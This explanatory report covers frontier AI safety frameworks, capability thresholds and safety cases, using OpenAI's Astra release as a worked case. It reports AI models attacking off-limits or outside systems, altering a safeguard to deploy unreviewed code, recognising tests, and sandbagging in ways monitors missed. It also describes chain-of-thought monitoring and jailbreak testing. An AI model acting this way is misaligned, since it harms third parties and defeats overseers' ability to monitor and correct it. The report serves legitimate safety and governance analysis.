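# What AI developers may do between crossing a capability threshold and completing the safety case

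## Capability thresholds, safety cases and the time between them

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Most of these companies have published policies that set capability thresholds in advance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must provide stronger safeguards or a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some frameworks call it an affirmative case.

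Building a safety case takes weeks or months, and the model already exists during that time. The interim period runs from when a model crosses a capability threshold, or its developer can't rule out that it has, until the safety case is complete. Because the model is new, its developer understands it less well than it will later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

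### Thresholds and the frameworks that set them

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which use capability thresholds. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), such policies have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

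Three of the frameworks matter most for the interim period. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first issued its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months.

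OpenAI tracks three areas of capability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets a High threshold for capabilities that could widen existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold for those that OpenAI says could open unprecedented ones.

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around "Critical Capability Levels". In version 3.0, which METR excerpts, each level is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. The levels cover misuse by people, machine learning research, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

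OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One is to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them (zero-day exploits) without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic sets one threshold at AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) obtain and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers novel weapons, and a model crosses it by replacing the scarce specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have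 to recruit.

Both companies define their thresholds in words that call for judgement, such as "many", "hardened" and "significantly", rather than by test scores, so two teams with the same results could disagree about whether a model has crossed one. xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, rely more on numerical benchmarks, but these have weaknesses too. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss emerging risks or give a warning too early. In July 2026 it revised its threshold for automated AI research again, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

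### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers in aerospace, car-making and other hazardous industries have since adopted them. The standard account for AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), divides a safety case into objectives (the claim the developer has to establish), arguments for why the claim holds, evidence for the arguments, and scope (the conditions under which the case is valid).

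An example safety case covers an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use, while an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones about specific dangerous abilities. The evidence includes test results, consultations with experts on where the danger lies, and a report from outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The scope covers the access arrangements and a margin for improvement in the model. If better prompting, better tools or further training take the model past that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

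A safety case covers one system, while a safety framework governs a whole company. The case must explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, as well as confirm that the company followed it. Readers of a safety case start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so good test results without an argument do not count as a safety case. Safety cases have a long history of use, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do, and that critics blame them for false assurance.

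### Why the case is rarely ready at the crossing

That illustration uses an "inability argument", which holds that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to do serious harm. This is the simplest kind of argument to make. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a reusable version for cyberattacks. But the argument fails once a model crosses the threshold. The developer must then argue either that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophe, and both arguments need different evidence from the tests that sufficed before. A developer with a sound safety case for its previous model may therefore have very little of the case it needs for the new one.

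Developers also cannot easily predict when a model will cross a threshold, because they measure capability on models that already exist and forecasts are rough. Anthropic's early testing method included a sixfold safety buffer, but the company dropped that figure in October 2024 because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine how wide the margin between current models and a threshold should be.

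Evidence about safeguards also has to come from the actual model. A filter that stops an older model from giving dangerous answers may not stop a stronger one that phrases them differently, and a monitor has to recognise the specific ways the new model misbehaves. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an example. During limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, staff saw failures that none of the company's pre-deployment tests had captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, and restored limited access. This case is a problem for the view that evidence should be complete before use begins, because the evidence came from using the model.

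In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases in training add further steps. A member of another team writes a dissenting report, the training team answers it, and senior leaders then review the case, each with a veto, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. When Anthropic sends a Risk Report to outside reviewers, it asks for their public comments within 30 days. Although that is a short time for such a review, it is a substantial part of a frontier model's life.

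Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers are partly responsible for this delay. Engineers in other industries begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas AI researchers have mostly written it afterwards to justify a release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and that testing is only one step among many. The criticism seems right about much of the case, since a developer can choose training data, design its monitoring and isolate its computers from the internet long before it measures anything. It seems less right about the rest, because an engine designer knows roughly what the engine will do, while AI developers keep finding abilities they had not planned. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives this "emergent complexity" as the reason the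 company treats rigorous safety cases as an aspiration for now.

For some models, the safety case may never be ready. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects developers under pressure to accept weak cases instead. Anthropic is more hopeful about biological misuse by people with basic training, and expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard there. But it says it cannot by itself guarantee safety for AI that could automate its research staff. If Westover is right about such models, the interim period has no natural end, and rules written for a period of a few weeks would in practice be permanent.

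### Four choices, and who bears the risk

A developer in the interim period can continue training the model, deploy it internally, deploy it externally with provisional safeguards, or pause.

Outsiders carry much of the risk of continued training, even though it looks like the most private of these activities. Westover stresses that thieves can steal a model the developer never releases, or the methods for making it. Training can also directly affect systems outside the company, because models often run code and use software tools during reinforcement learning, the stage in which they practise tasks and earn rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet after a 2026 incident in which its AI exploited the systems of Hugging Face, a company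 that hosts AI models. Another problem is that further training changes the model while the developer is still writing its safety case.

Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff and systems, beyond testing. The company benefits, often through faster research, and its own code and data are exposed first, but the harm could extend beyond the company. Anthropic warns that AI systems widely used inside an AI company could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained, as well as the evidence people use to judge their safety. Such manipulation would put users of later models at risk and make the safety case itself less trustworthy.

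External deployment makes the model available to anyone outside the developer, from a few testers to the public. During the interim period, it relies on provisional safeguards, which are incomplete or not yet shown by the developer to be adequate. External deployment puts potential victims of misuse at risk, most of whom will never use the model or agree to the risk. They may also benefit from it. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends heavily on who gets access first.

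A pause most visibly burdens the developer. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A long pause may also hurt others by postponing whatever good the model would do, and Anthropic contends that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument is convenient for a company that would rather not stop, and Anthropic itself wrote that the situation had not yet arisen. Pausing also leaves a risk of theft, because the model is still on the company's servers.

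In practice developers mix these choices. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it continued smaller training runs to check its safeguards, and it decided case by case which other research could resume. Continuing some work is commercially convenient, but it also lets a developer gather the evidence it needs to finish the safety case, which it could not do if it stopped running the model altogether. "Pause" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies which activities stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, accordingly treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately.

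### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

A developer that says a model is not ready may mean that it has not confirmed the capability, has not built the safeguards, or has built them but not shown that they are adequate.

Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is a measurement problem. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It did not report that the model met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. More testing resolves this kind of uncertainty, and may show that a model never crossed the threshold.

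Unbuilt safeguards are an engineering problem. A company can be certain that its model is dangerous and know exactly which isolated computers and monitoring systems it needs, but still not have them. It can start much of this work, such as isolating a network, before the model is finished.

A developer may have safeguards in place before it has evidence that they work. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers putting protections in place and assessing their effectiveness under separate headings. For its first biological threshold, Anthropic recommends a strong case that the protections are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. A filter can run for weeks without anyone learning whether it meets that standard. Because attackers adapt, a filter that met the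 standard when it was assessed can later stop meeting it.

The remedies can conflict. To confirm a capability, the developer has to run the model at full strength in a well-contained environment, so stopping all use would prolong the uncertainty. Where the safeguards do not exist yet, further use adds exposure and does little to get them built. To test finished safeguards, the developer needs skilled people to attack them, often outsiders who must be given access before the safeguards are known to work. A developer can also face more than one gap at once. In August 2026, OpenAI was still measuring Astra's capabilities when it paused the parts of its internal work on the model that did not yet meet the company's new security requirements.

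## A worked case: OpenAI's Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI published accounts of its work on Astra on 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September 2026, so outsiders can follow this interim period almost step by step. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident that July. But the company was already tightening its research security in response to the incident when Astra's test results came in, so it is hard to separate the delay caused by the incident from the delay caused by the results.

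### 7 August: a threshold OpenAI could not rule out

Based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. The announcement was not a determination, which is a developer's formal decision that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold. OpenAI tightened its safeguards anyway. This is precautionary activation, which means applying a threshold's safeguards before determining that the model has reached it.

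OpenAI continued the Astra work that already met its new security requirements, including training and evaluation, and stopped the rest. The requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on the networks and tools the model could access, and stronger protection for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Wherever Astra worked as an agent, automated monitors also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. If they found high-risk activity, they triggered a security response to review and interrupt it.

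A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). Some of the slowdown predated the announcement. At the Black Hat security conference earlier that week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

### 18 August: the pause in reinforcement learning

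Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but gave no start or end date. On 1 September it wrote that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident and had covered "certain training for Astra", so some of the two weeks may have come before 7 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause more directly to the capability threshold, reporting that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk and that its framework had committed it to pausing at that point. In its own post that day, OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. The pause is therefore poor evidence of how long a developer will stop because of a capability threshold alone.

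The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, as were a significant number of Astra workloads because OpenAI had not yet moved them into more secure environments. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research in the move. Smaller training runs and Astra work that already met the new rules continued.

By then, OpenAI's safeguards relied on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI designed its network controls so that a single compromised task or supporting service could not give access to the internet or other internal networks. Its earlier monitoring had focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not covered some runs in which models used tools. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

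OpenAI used small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produced. They passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which checked the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flagged a concern. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On those targets, a real breach could continue for about an hour after detection. That is a long time for an automated attack, so containing one depended heavily on the model's isolation.

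OpenAI's monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covered, though the share varied substantially between workloads. The estimate does not include engineers' time or research delays.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. She argued that developers need to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that no fixed delay guarantees this. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate but said its length and robustness would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most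 capable models unnecessary.

### 28 August to 3 September: restart, determination and release

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The larger runs it had paused were for future versions of Astra, so the restart did not affect the model it was about to release. But the company resumed work on a successor four days before it formally decided what Astra could do.

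OpenAI later disclosed that a new internal model, in training since that same day, 28 August, was showing unprecedented results on its benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that if a few days of training can put a model a generation ahead of Astra, pauses of this length will not mean much. That conclusion is a little hasty, since the new model may have drawn on months of earlier work, but it does point to a weakness in judging a developer's caution by the length of its pauses.

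The determination came on 1 September. OpenAI described the evidence more fully two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release. OpenAI's experts had set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

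Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, recorded 86 successes in 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened" systems, and its own expert-led evidence came from only a few, so it could have justified more testing. Instead, OpenAI took the more cautious reading of the mixed evidence. Mowshowitz, who is critical of much else in the release, agreed with the classification.

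By then the declaration placed little burden on OpenAI, which said in the same post that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. There was therefore no formal interim period between the determination and the finding that safeguards were sufficient. The actual interim lasted 27 days, from the announcement on 7 August to the release on 3 September, and for 25 of those days Astra had no official Critical status. A rule whose duties began only at the determination would have required nothing of OpenAI in August.

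An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). But OpenAI's written accounts describe a narrower pause, with some Astra training continuing through August.

### What the release evidence measured

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra launching attacks nobody had asked for. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI generated the fixed set of test prompts using attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models, and so expected those earlier models to do badly. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept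 out of Astra's training, which gives some protection against Astra having simply learned the test.

OpenAI ran this test on the bare model, without the filters that check requests and answers in the released product, so neither the 91.5% figure nor the 8.5% of requests that got through measures how the whole system would respond to an attacker. A fixed set of prompts also cannot show what happens when a person keeps adjusting an attack, so OpenAI separately tested Astra against attackers that adapted over several turns. Astra did better than its predecessors, but the more attempts an attacker gets, the harder it is for the model to withstand them all. Mowshowitz expects anyone determined to jailbreak Astra to succeed, and considers the monitoring outside the model the actual defence.

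The evidence on the model and its filters combined consists mostly of failed attacks. Known cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on a benchmark. Four private red-teaming organisations, which could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search, part of which used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations. OpenAI was still running a new round of this testing on 1 September, the day it declared the safeguards sufficient.

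After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test for unprompted attacks. It gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a vulnerable, off-limits target nearby. In the account of 1 September, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the off-limits target in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved only two planted services in an unusual setting.

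Critics doubted that the zero was good news. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought OpenAI might have trained away particular misbehaviours and left the underlying motives in place, though Greenblatt still guessed that Astra was better aligned than Sol. Mowshowitz would have welcomed a fall of between half and three quarters, but reads the fall to zero as a sign that Astra recognised the trap. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvement came from general techniques that long predated the incident, and that the company had added the test only recently. Chen conceded that the system card should have explained this better, and OpenAI revised the card on 9 September. Chen mostly answered the charge that OpenAI trained for the test, but didn't show whether Astra knew it was being watched.

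Mowshowitz's argument has its own problem, since it makes a perfect score count against the model. The outside testers' results give firmer grounds for doubt. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside parties in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often remarked that the setting might be simulated, and AISI could not yet say whether it would behave the same way in a real one. Apollo Research, a safety lab, had three days with the model and found that it voiced awareness of being tested in about half of samples at the maximum reasoning setting. Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions to be substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

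A more realistic test replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's internal records. Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked for emergency changes, and Astra altered a safeguard so that it could try to deploy unreviewed code to production. Astra still drew fewer flags than Sol after OpenAI removed the cases in which either model expressed suspicion that it was being tested. This seems to be the best alignment evidence, although OpenAI considers it more informative about internal use than about public release.

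The flags came from a monitor that judged Astra's chain of thought, and the safeguards of 7 August also relied on reading it. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less useful to monitors than Sol's. In one experiment, it told both models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour if Astra tried it covertly. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better in other experiments, and in most of these tests OpenAI had instructed the model to misbehave. Still, OpenAI justified release despite weaker monitoring by pointing to better alignment results, which are harder to trust because Astra often recognises tests.

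Much of this evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had assessed Sol at the High threshold, so Sol's worst failures were less dangerous. Astra could attack outsiders half as often as Sol and still pose a greater risk, if each attack were more likely to succeed. A safety case would need to state how much risk remained and argue that it was acceptable.

### Who could use the advanced cyber functions

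At launch, OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of "alpha testers". Forlini reports that a spokesperson described them as people and organisations, including the US government, that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to extend access next through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary users could give Astra defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits.

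OpenAI found that, with standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%. The programme left some limits in place, since Astra with this access fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests. But someone who took over a Daybreak account would gain much of what the filters withhold from the public. OpenAI includes compromised accounts among the threats it plans for, and requires individual members to turn on additional account security.

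OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to outside customers, with some gaps. Some API requests carry no lasting identifier, so the system cannot link them or automatically pause the conversation. The system also runs while the model is working, so harm can happen before it intervenes.

OpenAI expected its safeguards to block more legitimate work at launch than it wanted them to block in the long run. It had a commercial reason to loosen them as well as a public-spirited one. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

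### OpenAI's acts and its framework

If a model has Critical cyber capability, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI halted some development and continued the rest. Whether this complied with the clause depends on what counts as specifying the safeguards and controls. It also depends on whether the duty begins when a model might have reached the threshold or only when OpenAI says it has.

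OpenAI's conduct fits other parts of the framework more clearly. The framework directs OpenAI to begin work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination, and OpenAI did so. It also requires protections during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, and OpenAI applied them to Astra's training and testing from 7 August.

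In April 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not do so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress, and two weeks later the company classified Astra and approved its safeguards under the existing text. That text refers to set standards for the High threshold but leaves those for Critical to be specified later. OpenAI was therefore working out what a Critical model required while preparing to release one. Some of this was unavoidable, because no one had secured such a model before. It also meant that outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the result against.

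OpenAI made the decision internally. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews a Safeguards Report and makes a recommendation, senior leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI published a summary of the report on Astra and withheld details that could help attackers. It is reasonable to withhold some of the report for that reason, but outsiders have the test results without the full argument for why the remaining risk was low enough.

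## Deciding that the interim period has begun

A developer's obligations during the interim period depend on which event starts it. That event could be a score on a warning test, the developer's failure to rule the capability out, a formal determination, or a decision by an outside body. These events can come weeks apart for a single model. OpenAI made its formal determination about Astra 25 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability.

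### Four possible starting points

A warning test is a quick, usually automated test with a pass mark that the developer sets in advance. OpenAI calls its own "scalable evaluations" and gives each an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. A preset pass mark leaves little room for argument about whether a model passed, but the test measures only a proxy for the dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, acknowledges that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but that a model can pass them without having reached it.

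Scores can also be too low, because they depend on how hard the testers try. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

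If a duty starts when a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the burden of proof falls on the developer. Anthropic's May 2025 policy worked this way. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met that test if it had either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic then had to show that it had mapped the main threats, that the model lacked the relevant skills, and that a realistic attacker could not draw them out. It also had to forecast whether further work would change the answer before the next round of tests. Ideally it would finish testing and decide within about a month. If it could not make the case, it had to act as though the model had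 crossed the threshold, and check that the model had not also reached the next one. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule the threshold out.

A formal determination sets a clear date, but the developer controls when it is made. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The framework sets no deadline for any of these, so a determination can come late without anyone acting in bad faith.

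The word "determined" can be misleading. When OpenAI wrote on 18 August 2026 that it had "determined that Astra models may have" Critical cyber capability, it had decided only that the models might have crossed the threshold.

An outside body could decide when the interim period begins, instead of the developer. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether their arguments are adequate. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI currently gives an outsider that power over its own thresholds. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* comes closest, announcing in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This should make worrying results harder to overlook, but it doesn't let the evaluators decide when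 OpenAI's duties begin.

### Which starting point each company uses now

In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the starting point varies with the threshold. The policy no longer has a general rule that Anthropic will treat a threshold as crossed if it cannot rule that out. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, it is enough that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic suggests that the first safety argument can be fairly simple if the risk is "merely plausible". For automated research, Anthropic has to determine that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. For the lower biological and chemical threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its existing protections.

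Declaring that a threshold has been crossed also matters less than it used to. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Now a crossing mostly triggers recommendations that Anthropic makes for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following alone.

OpenAI's practice has been more cautious than its written framework. The April 2025 text ties required safeguards mainly to capabilities a model has reached, although it also calls for extreme caution with models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. It has no general rule for cases where OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI reports in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing the threshold in such cases, "even in the absence of direct evidence",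 but it has not promised to keep doing so.

OpenAI may be moving away from using thresholds to trigger safety requirements for training. In September 2026, it wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, no one would first have to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify the rule.

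Google DeepMind relies most openly on warning tests. Under version 3.0 of its framework, it sets alert thresholds that a model should cross before reaching a Critical Capability Level, and then assesses how close the model is to that level.

### Who decides, and who finds out

In both companies the final decision rests with the chief executive or someone close to that office.

| Framework | Who decides | Who must be told, and when |
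|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, before deployment goes ahead |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, promptly after approval of a Risk Report; the public, within 30 days of a finding that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater misalignment or research-automation risks than those already analysed in public |
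| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | A board committee, with no deadline; the public, for major deployments |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. In 2025, the board and the Trust learned of a decision to deploy before Anthropic acted on it. Now they may learn of it afterwards, unless Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors. If it does, both must approve the Risk Report.

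In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than the company's standard protections. The governance commitments in the current policy don't include this promise. Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities, but sets no deadline for doing so, when a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company has not mitigated.

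Anthropic also shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation. This access probably makes a crossing harder to hide than one would expect from the formal reporting lines.

At OpenAI, the advisory group cannot block a decision by withholding its advice, because leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, but only if it knows about it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In either case, the advisory group depends on staff to produce the evidence it reviews.

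None of these rules sets a deadline that starts with the first alarming test result. Anthropic's 30 days begin when it reaches a conclusion about the model's risks, and it has no time limit for reaching one.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the safeguards for ASL-3, the third of the AI Safety Levels in its policy at the time. It had not determined that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for every earlier model, but it could not for Opus 4 because of the model's knowledge of the subject, and it wanted to study the question further. It also argued that activating the safeguards early would let it learn from running them and would simplify later releases. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards,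 and it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with the safeguards it had used before.

OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a virtual computer. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI said the classification was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the system could do this. In June, it had outlined the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the threshold.

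Anthropic was following a rule, while OpenAI made a similar decision at its own discretion. But eight days before the launch, when it would have to meet its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may well have been, but the timing makes the activation look a little less strict.

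Neither precaution was brief. Under its current policy, Anthropic will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so very little now depends on whether Opus 4 itself crossed the threshold. OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released the first model that it "treated as High capability" in that area. Astra is the clearest case of a precaution that led to a determination.

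### The case for acting before the determination

Activating stronger safeguards as a precaution protects people while testing continues. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for testing and a decision, and laboratory studies can take much longer. If a developer keeps its old safeguards until the results show that the model has crossed the threshold, it can't recall any weights or dangerous advice that people have already copied or received. A developer that activates safeguards unnecessarily loses money and frustrates some legitimate users, but it can relax them later. When the possible harm is mass death, this difference seems a strong argument for activating them early, even if the chance of a crossing is fairly low.

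Starting safeguards before experts agree that a model has crossed a threshold also lowers the stakes of disputes over the threshold's loose wording. The experts can then take the time they need to resolve uncertainties about the test without delaying protection.

But this also makes the determination much less urgent, and the developer may never make one. If the full safety case falls due only after a determination, it may then never fall due. Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the problem. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher required an affirmative case about the risks of misalignment. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote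 the policy, and the current version has no threshold at this level, so the affirmative case for Opus 4.6 never formally fell due.

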